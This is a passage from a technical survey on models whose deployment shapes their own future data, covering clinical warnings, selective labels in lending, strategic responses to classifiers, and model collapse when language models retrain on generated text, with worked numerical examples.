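Good accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a medical model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses models that, once deployed, still accurately separate high-risk from low-risk patients even though using them has harmed patients. The paper also points out that worse separation may be a sign of benefit, since a patient saved by a warning counts as a false alarm. To tell whether the model helps, the hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it.

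Some medical models prevent the outcome from being measured at all. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) uses Stanford hospital records to simulate deploying models that flag blood tests with predictable results. If doctors skip the flagged tests, they save money but lose the results that would show whether the flags were right.

### Training on the model's own labels

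An institution can fill in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions. This takes little effort, but *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) shows that it can make the model accept a steadily larger share of applicants when applicants adapt to the model.

In their model, a college admits students each year. Applicants know last year's rule and improve their features if admission is worth the effort. Unlike gaming, these changes make them more likely to be qualified. The college then adds many applicants labelled by its own model, and a few labelled by people, to its training data.

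Suppose the training data contain four students, two of them qualified. Four new applicants improve enough to meet the rule, and the model labels all four as qualified, though only three are. People label two more students, one as qualified and one as unqualified. Seven of the ten students in the training data are now labeled qualified, up from half, so the next model accepts more people.

Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises every round, and that it approaches 100 per cent if people label a small enough share of the new cases. The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall, because as the rule becomes easier to meet, fewer applicants need to improve, and they don't need to improve as much. Under certain conditions on how features and qualification are distributed, this share falls every round after the first response, though never below what it was before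 anyone responded.

Both trends appeared in simulations with 100 human labels for every 2,000 from the model, including one based on German credit data. The proofs assume that the model can fit its training data perfectly and that human labels have the same quality every year.

The remedy is to draw each label at random, using the predicted probability. If 100 applicants each have a 60 per cent chance of being qualified, the model's yes-or-no rule would label all of them as qualified, while random draws would label about 60 as qualified. This stops the share of positive labels from rising just because applicants have crossed the threshold.

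Random labels stabilise the process but add no information about anyone. If the people who label cases underrate one group, the retrained model keeps underrating it. Xie and Zhang found that using ordinary model labels for the underrated group and random labels for the other could make acceptance rates nearly equal for a while. In one simulation, the gap was smallest after five rounds and then grew in the other direction, so the college would have had to stop retraining after the fifth round.

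### Bounding the unknown outcomes

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study retraining when a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. They ask whether retraining can still approach a stable point, which is the model that best fits the data its own deployment produces. They first show that ordinary retraining can miss the stable point by the greatest possible distance, even when applicants don't respond to the model.

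In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90 per cent of them and 1 for the rest. The model estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ must lie between 0 and a limit such as 5. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance is at least 50 per cent. If the lender saw every outcome, the best θ would be 0. The model would then estimate a 50 per cent chance for everyone, so everyone would get a loan.

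But if the lender starts with any positive θ, it accepts only the applicants at x = 1. They all repay, so θ = 5 fits their loans best. The retrained model gives the other 90 per cent of applicants a 0.7 per cent chance of repaying, and further retraining doesn't change that prediction. Its average loss is below 0.01 on accepted loans but about 4.5 over all applicants, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. The model is unusually crude because it lacks a constant term, which would let it predict repayment for everyone. A real lender's error would probably be smaller.

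The proposed solution keeps the refused applicants in the training data and uses a range for their unknown outcomes. Suppose the lender knows that a refused applicant's chance of repaying is between l and u. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the applicant would repay and ℓ₀ its loss if not. If the true chance is c, the expected loss is

ℓ₀ + c(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

This is a straight line in c, so the worst case is at l or u. Valdrighi and colleagues replace the worst case with a smooth upper bound:

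ℓ₀ + log(exp(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + exp(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))).

The bound doesn't depend on the unknown outcome, and it keeps the curvature that gives training a single best solution. The loss for accepted applicants is unchanged.

For example, if the range is 10 to 30 per cent and the model predicts 20 per cent, the expected loss is between 0.36 and 0.64, and the bound is 1.20. The bound is loose, but training depends only on its slope, which is the same as if the applicant had a 21 per cent chance of repaying. If the lender knows nothing and uses a range of 0 to 100 per cent, the bound pulls the prediction towards 50 per cent.

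The ranges come from accepted applicants with similar features. Suppose applicants with certain features repay 55 per cent of the time, and the chance of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance in feature space. A refused applicant one unit away then has a 40 to 70 per cent chance of repaying, and at two units the range is 25 to 85 per cent. If the model doesn't affect how features relate to repayment, every past loan stays useful, and the ranges can only narrow.

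Retraining is guaranteed to eventually stay within κ/(1 − η) of the stable point. Here κ is the largest difference, in a single round, between the model trained with the bound and the model trained with every outcome, and η is εβ/γ from the convergence theorem, which must be below 1. If κ is 0.1, the distance is at most 0.2 when η is 0.5, and at most 1 when η is 0.9. Fewer refusals and narrower ranges reduce κ.

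Valdrighi and colleagues prove only that their method stays nearby, not that it converges. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if people respond to yes-or-no decisions, since a tiny change in the model can then cause a large change in the data.

A test of the new method used simulated applicants based on US credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Lending decisions changed applicants' credit scores, and the training loss included a penalty for unequal average scores between Black and white applicants. The new method came closest to the stable point that a lender who could see every applicant's outcome would reach, and its loss was nearly the same as that lender's. Retraining on accepted applicants alone ended further from that point, and adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds hardly helped. A method that requires every applicant to have some chance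 of acceptance diverged.

When feedback was stronger, an older method that estimates the missing labels also matched the loss of a lender that sees every outcome, even though it ended further from the stable point. A model's distance from the stable point is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it predicts.

These tests assumed that the lender knew the 0.15 limit on how fast repayment changes. A lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn that limit from accepted loans, because repayment might change abruptly among the people it refuses. In a further test, the lender accepted 2,000 applicants at random and estimated a limit of 0.287. Its loss rose by only 0.001, though its distance from the stable point grew from 0.212 to 0.363. A lender without expert knowledge of the limit may therefore still need to accept some applicants at random to estimate it.

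### The price of seeing what was hidden

Random acceptance costs a lender money when its model is right to reject the applicants. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $4,000, so the lender breaks even at a 20 per cent default rate. If it makes 100 test loans to self-employed applicants and 25 per cent default, it loses $25,000. If only 12 per cent default, it earns $40,000 and learns that it can profitably lend to the whole group.

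The loans also have to count for enough in training. If the lender accepts 2 per cent of the people it would otherwise refuse, each of them stands for 50 applicants and needs an importance weight of 50. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 applicants pass the model and the other 1,000 have an average default rate of 40 per cent:

| Share of the 1,000 accepted at random | Extra loans | Weight of each | Expected cost | Effective sample size |
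|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 50 | $20,000 | 1,695 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | $100,000 | 5,263 |
| 50% | 500 | 2 | $500,000 | 9,091 |

The lender has to record each applicant's chance of acceptance at the time of the decision, or it can't compute the weights later. It can save money by making most of its test loans to people just beyond the cutoff. A test loan to someone with a 22 per cent risk loses $100 on average, while one to someone with a 60 per cent risk loses $2,000. But the lender learns little from these loans about people far beyond the cutoff, so it has to give them at least a small chance of acceptance too.

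A lender can put bounds on the unknown outcomes without making extra loans, but the range may be too wide to use. If a lender accepts 70 per cent of applicants and 8 per cent of them default, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 5.6 to 35.6 per cent. If the lender assumes that between 10 and 40 per cent of refused applicants would default, the range narrows to between 8.6 and 17.6 per cent, but the narrowing comes entirely from that assumption.

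Hospitals can record whether each warning led to treatment. Vaid and colleagues tried adding this record as a feature, and also tried dropping treated patients from the training data. In the intensive-care test, these changes mostly restored one measure of accuracy but not specificity. In the kidney test, they made no noticeable difference when many warnings worked.

Dropping treated patients recreates the selective-labels problem, because the patients who remain are mostly those the model rated as safe. Recording treatment is better in principle, because a model can then estimate what the risk would be without treatment. But if doctors treat everyone with a certain warning sign, there are no untreated patients with that sign to learn from. Vaid and colleagues still argue for tracking how staff use predictions, because otherwise no one can tell which records in the archive were altered by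 a model.

### When random acceptance is wrong

Adam and colleagues reject random decisions in hospitals because, they argue, doctors would lose trust in a system that gave inconsistent predictions for similar patients. A more basic objection is that doctors should not withhold a treatment they know works in order to improve a model's training data. If nobody knows whether acting on the warnings helps, a randomised trial with patients' consent can be ethical, and it would also measure the effect of acting on them, which can't be learned from the model's accuracy.

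In lending, random acceptance is easier to defend than random refusal because it gives people something they asked for. But a borrower who defaults ends up with debts and a damaged credit record. Where the law requires lenders to check that borrowers can afford a loan, a lender can't ignore a failed check to run an experiment. A lender could also break discrimination law by giving one sex or ethnic group a better chance of random acceptance. It can reduce these risks by keeping the loans small, offering them to people near the cutoff, and giving everyone with the same score the same chance.

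Random decisions are harder to justify when they could harm someone other than the decision-maker. A court that released dangerous defendants at random would endanger people who never agreed to take part, and a defendant with a right to a reasoned decision could object to a lottery. An employer with ten vacancies can't hire a random applicant without turning away someone who looked better. Sending a police patrol to a random district does little harm by comparison, though stopping random people there would do more.

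When random acceptance isn't an option, differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace it. If some loan officers are more lenient than others and applicants reach them more or less by chance, the lenient officers' loans show how some of the people strict officers refuse would have repaid. A lender may also be able to learn from a credit bureau whether the people it refused repaid loans from its competitors, though those loans may have had different interest rates. Neither source covers applicants whom everyone refuses.

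## Anticipating the response instead of chasing it

A retrained model fits data that people produced in response to the previous model. The lender could instead predict how the data would change under each candidate model, and deploy the one that does best on the data predicted for it. In the cutoff example, that means going straight to 60. The calculation is harder when there are dozens of features and the lender doesn't know how people will respond. Methods for doing it differ mainly in how much the lender has to know about the people it scores.

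### Training on simulated responses

Levanon and Rosenfeld start with data that nobody has gamed and a formula for what it costs people to change their features. Their method, strategic empirical risk minimisation, has four steps.

1. Take a candidate model f.
2. For each person in the training data, compute Δ_f(x), the features this person would present if the lender deployed f, given what it costs to change them.
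3. Measure f's loss on the simulated features, using the person's original outcome.
4. Adjust f to lower the loss, and repeat.

The method therefore chooses f to minimise

Σ L(Δ_f(x_i), y_i, f).

Ordinary training uses x_i in place of Δ_f(x_i). Here f appears twice because it determines both how people change their features and how the lender then judges them.

The adjustment in step 4 is difficult because training normally relies on gradients, and people's responses to a yes-or-no decision change in jumps. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the decision, which switches from −1 to 1 at the boundary, with a smooth curve:

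σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1).

Here z is the model's score, and a smaller τ makes the curve steeper. Simulated applicants now weigh a gradual gain against the cost, so the features they choose change smoothly with the model.

This curve is a difference of two convex functions, which makes each applicant's best response easier to find. The program replaces the first function with a straight line that touches it at the current guess. The resulting curve has a single peak, which standard software can find. The program then draws a new line at that peak and repeats, usually no more than five times. The software can also calculate how the peak would move if the model changed slightly, which gives the gradient for step 4.

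An ordinary classifier for detecting spammers in a social network was 81 per cent accurate without gaming and about 54 per cent accurate after simulated gaming. Strategic training restored accuracy to about 80 per cent. An older algorithm that assumed the wrong kind of cost of gaming reached 69 per cent at best, and fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, as the true costs diverged from its assumption. On the financial records of firms at risk of bankruptcy, strategic training improved a neural network's accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points.

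The people in these tests responded according to the same cost formula the method used in training, and the ordinary classifier was never retrained. The results therefore show that ignoring a predictable response makes a classifier perform worse, but not that anticipating the response works better than retraining.

### Following the full gradient

A lender that has no formula for people's costs can measure their response while it updates the model. The performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), depends on θ in two ways, so its slope is the sum of two effects:

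- the **direct effect**, which is how the loss changes with θ while the data stay fixed
- the **response effect**, which is how the loss changes because θ moves the data.

Retraining accounts for the direct effect of a change but not for how people respond to it. Suppose a lender that charges a monthly card fee of θ dollars gets 10 − 2θ thousand customers. Its revenue, θ(10 − 2θ) thousand dollars, is highest at a fee of $2.50. But if the lender treats the number of customers as fixed, a higher fee always looks better, so it keeps raising the fee until it reaches $5 and has no customers left. The direct effect of an extra dollar is 10 − 2θ thousand dollars. The response effect is −2θ thousand dollars, because the lender loses 2,000 customers who would each have paid θ dollars. The two effects add up to zero at $2.50.

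In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) estimate the response effect from successive deployments with an algorithm called performative gradient descent.

1. Assume that the data have a known form, such as a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and that their mean depends on θ in an unknown way.
2. Make the first few updates using the direct effect alone, recording θ and the mean of the data each time.
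3. Divide the changes in the mean by the changes in θ to estimate how fast the mean moves.
4. Add the response effect to the direct effect, update θ in the direction that lowers the loss, deploy the new model and return to step 3.

If the lender has 8,000 customers at a fee of $1 and 7,000 at $1.50, the estimated slope is −1,000/0.50, or −2,000 customers per dollar. At $1.50, the direct effect is 7,000 and the response effect is 1.5 × (−2,000) = −3,000. Their sum is positive, so the lender should raise the fee further.

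For a normally distributed z with mean μ and variance σ², the response effect on the loss is the average of

ℓ(θ; z) × (slope of the mean) × (z − μ)/σ².

When the mean rises, high values of z become more common. If those cases have high losses, the average is positive and the response increases the risk.

The slope in step 3 is sensitive to noise. If each customer count could be wrong by 100, a slope measured over a 50-cent change in the fee could be wrong by 400 customers per dollar. Over a 5-cent change, it could be wrong by 4,000, twice the true slope. Larger changes reduce this error but miss any curve in the response. The algorithm also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. Izzo and colleagues consider that practical because many systems are updated every few days, but a lender that releases a 20-parameter model once a month would need almost two years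 of releases before it could start using the algorithm.

Izzo and colleagues tested the algorithm only on synthetic data. In a simulation where spammers adapted to a filter, its loss was about 9 per cent lower than that of gradient steps that ignored the response. In a regression problem, it reduced the loss more than tenfold. In a pricing problem with five goods, full retraining left every price at the maximum allowed, as in the card example.

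### When the gradient leads to the optimum

Following even an exact gradient can lead to a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. This cannot happen if the performative risk is convex. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that the risk is convex if the sensitivity ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit below which retraining is guaranteed to converge, and a condition called mixture dominance holds. This condition means that, for any fixed model, the loss on data produced by a compromise between two deployed models is no higher than the loss on a corresponding mixture of the data those two models produce.

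Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the worst possible model. Suppose the outcome is z = 0.75θ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, so that γ and β are both 1. For any fixed z, the best θ is z. Starting from θ = 1, retraining gives 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42, and approaches zero. The performative risk, which is the loss after the outcome responds to θ, is −0.25θ². Each retraining reduces the loss on the latest data, but the performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 and −0.08, towards its maximum of zero. Descending the full gradient would move θ back towards 1.

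For some kinds of response, the performative risk is convex no matter how strong the response is. Miller and colleagues give the example of forecasting an election margin when a predicted landslide keeps voters at home. If the forecast shifts the margin in proportion to the model's parameters and the loss is squared error, any local minimum of the risk is also a global minimum.

### Fitting a response model from past deployments

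The lender can estimate the optimum from past releases instead of approaching it one release at a time. If it charges $1 and then $2 and gets 8,000 and 6,000 customers, it can fit a straight line through those points and calculate that $2.50 is the best fee, although it has never charged that much. Miller and colleagues do this for responses that shift the data in proportion to θ. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, extend it to other forms of response.

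1. Deploy models with randomly chosen parameters and record the data each one produces.
2. Choose a family of possible responses, described by a few unknown numbers β, and find the β that fits the records best.
3. Use the fitted response to calculate the performative risk of every candidate, and deploy the one with the lowest.

Step 3 needs only computing time. Step 2 can be simple if the lender knows roughly what people do. When people move just far enough to pass a threshold, the lender can count how many end up exactly on it. In the cutoff example, 11 per cent of applicants appear at a score of 50. The same share originally scored between 40 and 50, so the limit must be 10 points.

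Miller and colleagues tested their version on the simulated loan applicants described earlier. It needed a few thousand cases to settle, while a method that assumed nothing about the response had not settled after a million. When applicants responded strongly, the fitted model was nearly as accurate as when they responded weakly, but two forms of continual retraining stopped improving early. Retraining was also less accurate than the fitted model when the response was weak, which Miller and colleagues interpret as further evidence against stable points. But in that setting a coefficient of 1 moved a feature by only 0.0001 standard deviations. Feedback that weak can hardly explain the difference, so the retrained models may have been slower to fit the data.

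The fitted response will usually be wrong to some extent. Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen model's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all θ, between the calculated risk and the true risk that would remain even with unlimited data. The statistical error comes from fitting β to a limited sample. The factor of 2 is there because the calculation can underestimate the chosen model's risk and also overestimate the true optimum's.

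Suppose a forecast θ between 0 and 1 raises the chance of the outcome to 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², but the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With plenty of data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted β is 0.275.

| Method | Forecast | Actual frequency | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (stable point) | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.216 |
| Optimising against the straight line | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.205 |
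| True optimum | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

The straight line is wrong, but using it still recovers about two-thirds of what retraining loses. The excess risk is 0.005, well below the theorem's upper bound of 0.05. As in the earlier coin example, the lower risk comes from making the outcome more predictable.

The guarantee also covers populations in which most people respond predictably and the rest may respond in any way. If 5 per cent are unpredictable and no single loss exceeds 1, they add at most 0.2 to the excess risk. This bound is too loose to reassure a lender whose total risk is around 0.2.

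Methods that assume no particular form of response avoid the misspecification error but learn much more slowly. For a model with ten parameters, halving the statistical part of the plug-in error takes about four times as much data. Halving the error guaranteed for a search method by Jagadeesan and others, which assumes only that the response is limited, takes about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as much. In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the plug-in method quickly settled near the optimum even when they gave it the wrong cost formula or left out a curved part of the response. They tested it only on synthetic data and warn that it may be of little use to someone who knows almost nothing about how people respond.

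*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the plug-in model and the true optimum, instead of the difference in their risks. The distance shrinks to zero if the chosen family contains the true response. Otherwise, it depends on how sharply the risk curves. If the calculated risk is always within m of the true risk and has curvature of at least λ, a simple bound on the distance is 2√(m/λ). With m = 0.01 and λ = 1, the parameters could be off by 0.2, although the chosen model's risk is at most 0.02 too high. A lender that wants to interpret the parameters, for example to explain how much income matters, therefore needs a more accurate response model than one that only wants a low loss.

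### When only outcomes respond

The problem is easier if a prediction can't change people's features and affects only the outcome of the person it is about. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Kim and Perdomo for this case. It learns the probability of each outcome given a person's features and the prediction they received, then chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss for each person.

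Suppose a school gives extra help to pupils it predicts won't graduate. In one group, 60 per cent graduate without help and 80 per cent with it. Predicting that they will graduate is right 60 per cent of the time, and predicting that they won't is right only 20 per cent of the time, because they then get help. A school that minimises prediction errors would therefore predict that they will graduate and withhold the help. If its loss instead counted pupils who don't graduate, the school would flag the group, which lowers the loss from 40 to 20 per cent, and it could make this change using the same probabilities, without collecting new data.

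It does need records of similar pupils who received different predictions. If the old model flagged everyone in the group, randomly varying the predictions could provide such records, but this would have the same ethical limits as random acceptance.

### Features that cause the outcome

Most of these methods treat changes in features as gaming, but a borrower who pays off debt to improve a score may also become less likely to default. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) separate causal features, which affect the outcome, from correlative ones, which only help to predict it. They also allow for hidden causes, such as job security.

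For example, suppose borrowers who wear Oxford shoes default at a rate of 5 per cent and those who wear sneakers at 15 per cent. If 200 sneaker wearers switch and join 100 people who already wore Oxfords, the default rate among Oxford wearers becomes (5 + 30)/300, or 11.7 per cent, so the relation between shoes and default has changed. Now suppose the two groups differ in debt instead of shoes, and that debt causes the extra defaults. If 200 people pay off their debts, their default rate falls to 5 per cent, and the old relation still holds.

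Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that if a model uses only causal features and these are independent of the hidden causes, people's responses cause only covariate shift, so reweighting works again. Independence matters because if people with insecure jobs (a hidden cause) also tend to have more debt, paying off the debt removes only part of their extra risk.

Using only causal features discards information, since correlative features can reveal something about the hidden causes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld therefore keep both kinds of features and simulate changes in outcomes as well as in features.

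1. Use ungamed data to estimate how the outcome depends on both kinds of feature.
2. Train the model on simulated responses. For people who move, predict a new outcome from their new causal features and their original correlative ones.
3. Deploy the model and collect the new features and outcomes.
4. Estimate what the correlative features of these people were before they moved, add the corrected records to the data, and repeat.

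An optional term in the loss encourages people to move to feature combinations that are rare in the data, so the lender can learn what happens there.

They compared this method with retraining over ten rounds, using real features from two data sets but simulated responses and outcomes. Welfare is the average value of people's decisions minus what they spent on changing their features.

| Method | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam | Welfare, card fraud |
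|---|---|---|---|
| Train once and ignore responses | 66.7% | 75.4% | 0.25 |
| Retrain every round | 75.8% | 77.2% | −0.06 |
| Simulate features only | 78.4% | 84.0% | −0.16 |
| Simulate features and outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% | −0.48 |
| The same, with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% | −0.65 |

Anticipating changes in features improved on retraining by 3 to 7 percentage points, and anticipating changes in outcomes added another 8. In the spam test, the researchers made one causal feature helpful in moderation and harmful in excess. The method that assumed fixed outcomes had an estimated accuracy of 91 per cent but an actual accuracy of 84 per cent, because it gave people an incentive to increase that feature until their outcomes got worse.

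In the fraud test, the most accurate method improved outcomes for a net 12 per cent of people but produced the lowest welfare. It led 60 per cent of people to change their features, compared with 25 per cent under retraining, and the burden of changing outweighed the benefit, leaving people worse off on average despite the improved outcomes.

The lender has to specify which features are causal. Accuracy declined slowly as the researchers mislabelled more features. Even with every label wrong, the method was at least as accurate as the one that simulated features only. Discarding the mislabelled features reduced accuracy faster.

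The lender can't tell from a model's accuracy which features are causal. People with savings may default less because savings protect them in a bad month, or because cautious people both save and repay. Both explanations fit the same records, but rewarding savings makes borrowers safer only if the first is true. Horowitz and Rosenfeld report that Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) proved that learning to encourage improvement always involves solving a causal inference problem of this kind. The lender therefore needs an experiment, a natural source of variation, or knowledge from outside the data.

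### The burden on qualified people

A rule that anticipates gaming is usually stricter, which makes acceptance harder for qualified people too. Milli and colleagues (2019) study this effect as the social burden, the least that qualified people must do to be accepted. In the cutoff example, qualified applicants must add 55 points in total at the error-free cutoff of 60, compared with 15 at the cutoff of 55, where retraining stalls.

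Levanon and Rosenfeld include this burden in training by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ × Σ (lowest cost of reaching an accepted set of features), summed over qualified people.

With a larger λ, training favours rules that qualified people can meet easily. Levanon and Rosenfeld also tried penalties based on people's average benefit minus the burden of adapting, and on recourse, meaning whether someone the model refuses can get accepted by making a manageable change. On credit-card data with simulated responses, a mild penalty of each kind improved the measure it targeted with little or no loss of accuracy. Several rules were about equally accurate, and the penalty favoured one that was easier on applicants. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy, so a lender has to decide how many extra errors it will accept to reduce the burden on qualified people.

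### When people don't respond as predicted

Simulated applicants know the rule and calculate exactly whether changing their score is worthwhile, but real applicants may never have heard of the rule. Anticipating a response that doesn't come can be worse than retraining. If nobody in the cutoff example changed their score, a lender that had set the cutoff at 60 would refuse ten qualified people, while ordinary training would set it at 50 and make no mistakes.

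People also differ in what they can change. If only half the applicants at each score could add points, every cutoff from 50 to 60 would produce five errors on average. A stricter cutoff would keep out more people who game the rule, but it would also refuse just as many more qualified people who can't. The lender would need another feature to tell the two groups apart.

Levanon and Rosenfeld provide two examples with invented data. In one, changing one feature forced a change in another, but the lender assumed that people could change each feature freely. Its model, which anticipated gaming, was 52 per cent accurate, compared with 89 per cent for a model that ignored gaming and 98 per cent for one that learned how the features were linked. In the other, people could change their features twice as much as the lender assumed, which reduced accuracy from nearly 100 to 74 per cent.

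Training for the worst case within a range of possible costs raised the figure from 74 per cent to 91 per cent. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar approach by Xue and Sun, which considers every response within a chosen distance of the best guess and minimises the highest risk among them. Xue and Sun found that this can keep the true risk low even when the guess is far off. The range still has to include something close to the true response. Preparing for the strongest plausible gaming can also make the rule stricter than necessary, which raises the burden on qualified people.

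Fitting the response to data avoids some of these mistakes, but slow adjustment and changes in the economy can distort the fit, just as they distort a comparison before and after a release. A lender also can't responsibly deploy models with completely random parameters. If it keeps the parameters close to those of its current model, it limits the harm but has to extrapolate further. Halving the spread of the parameters doubles the uncertainty about the slope of the fitted response.

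### How far performance can change after release

When the lender can't predict the response, it may still know roughly how strong it can be. Suppose the deployed model has parameters θ, and the lender tests a candidate θ′ on current data. Releasing the candidate moves the data by at most ε‖θ′ − θ‖, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement. The candidate's loss after release is therefore within

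Lε‖θ′ − θ‖

of its loss on current data.

If L = 1, ε = 0.1 and the current loss is 0.20, a candidate at a distance of 0.5 with a loss of 0.18 on current data could have a loss anywhere between 0.13 and 0.23 once deployed, so releasing it might make things worse. At a distance of 0.1, the range would be 0.17 to 0.19, and the improvement would be certain apart from sampling error. A candidate at a distance of 0.5 with a loss of 0.30 on current data can't do better than 0.25, so the lender can reject it without trying it. The search method by Jagadeesan and others uses this kind of bound to learn about models that haven't been deployed.

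The bound holds for any response within the limit, but the lender has to know the limit, and for yes-or-no decisions ε can be infinite. A series of small, safe updates can also stop well short of the optimum, because the bound doesn't account for any benefit from people's response.

### Matching the method to the cause

A 2026 survey of the field by Kehrenberg and colleagues found that few researchers had run experiments in the real world. A firm sees only how people respond to the model it deployed, and people may take years to change their finances. Researchers therefore usually add a simulated response to an existing data set. The field experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran in Kenya is an important exception, and it supports anticipating how hard it is for people to change their behavior. No test described here compares anticipation with repeated retraining on a real population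 that adapts over several rounds.

A lender may face several of these situations at once, such as a recession while some customers game its model. It can use a holdout to separate the two effects and respond to each differently.

| Diagnosis | Method | What the lender must know | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside drift | Reweight old cases if only the inputs changed; otherwise retrain on new outcomes | Whether the relation between features and outcome has changed | Real data |
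| Mild response | Keep retraining and keep a holdout | That the response is weak | Theory and simulated responses |
| Predictable gaming | Train on simulated responses, or fit a response model and optimise against it | What people can change and at what cost, or how they responded to several different models | Simulated responses and the Kenyan experiment |
| Real improvement | Predict changes in outcomes as well as features | Which features cause the outcome | Simulated responses and outcomes |
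| Unknown response | Make small updates within the bound, and vary the model at random to learn more | An upper limit on the strength of the response | Theory and simulated responses |

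## Retraining language models and reward models on data they shaped

The lender's model changes its future data by influencing what borrowers do. A language model can change its future data more directly, because people publish the text it writes online, where developers collect training data for the next model. Two more feedback loops arise when developers train a language model to give answers that people like. One runs through a second model that predicts people's preferences, and the other runs through users' ratings.

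### Model output in later training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a simple version of the first loop. In each round, people label m new cases and the current model labels k more. A new model then trains on both batches and all the earlier data.

The effect of retraining a model on its own labels depends on how the model chooses them. Suppose a data set contains pictures of healthcare workers whose jobs can't be identified from the picture, and two-thirds are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A model that always gives the most likely label calls every new picture a nurse. If adding the pictures it labels doubles the size of the data set, the share of nurses rises from 67 to 83 per cent. If the model instead picks labels at random in the same proportions as the original data, the remedy Xie and Zhang proposed for the college, the share stays at about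 67 per cent.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the total drift. Suppose a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and δ doesn't grow as the data set does. The bias then never moves further than

δ × (m + k)/m

from its level in the human data. If the model labels 80 per cent of new cases, the limit is 5δ.

This limit is useful only when δ is small. In one test, 70 per cent of the pictures in certain categories showed women, but the first model predicted "female" for 90 per cent of the pictures in those categories. With δ at 20 points, the limit allowed any outcome, and after 16 rounds the share was 97 per cent. In a test on recognising animals and vehicles, δ was much smaller. The share of pictures the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, and accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the data set had grown tenfold. Retraining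 can therefore be worthwhile even when it amplifies a bias.

Taori and Hashimoto also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on a mixture in which it had written 80 per cent of the new text. When the model generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, the average number of quotation marks per passage, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it picked words at random from the more likely ones, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overfitting the first version of the model to its training data reduced the final average for the search method from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model memorised more of its training data.

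### How rare text disappears

Random sampling preserves proportions only on average. Suppose a phrase appears once in every 1,000 sentences, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences from its predecessor. The phrase has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first batch. If it is missing, a model that copies the frequencies in its training data would never write it, and neither would its successors. If people wrote 100 of the 1,000 sentences in each round, the phrase would have about a 10 per cent chance of returning in any round.

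Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of decline model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text its predecessor had generated. Quality fell over the generations, but much less when they kept 10 per cent of the original articles in the training data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that models first lose rare content and later produce only a narrow range of outputs.

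### Keeping the original data

In most early experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the output to the existing data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection the same size as the original, and they trained the next model from scratch.

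Test error rose with the number of generations when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when old and new stories accumulated. The larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the replacement sets grew at the same rate. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data here only means data from outside the retraining loop.

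A linear regression shows why the old data help. The first model trains on real data and has error c. Each later model trains on outcomes that earlier models generated, with new random noise in every batch.

| Training data for generation n | Error | Error at generation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | c × n | 20c |
| Latest model's output only, in a batch n times as large | c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | 3.6c |
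| Original data and all later output | c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | 1.6c |
| The same amount of real data | c/n | 0.05c |

When data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so the effect of its noise on the model is scaled by 1/n. This adds c/n² to the squared error, where c is the amount the first batch adds. These terms sum to at most cπ²/6, so the squared error never exceeds about 1.64c.

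The table also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether collapse is avoidable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, which accumulating data prevents here. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares mixed data with real data alone and concludes that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Both descriptions fit the regression, where the error stays below 1.64c but is 32 times what the same amount of real data would give.

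Accumulation doesn't always work this well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse in models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but that other models can still collapse severely.

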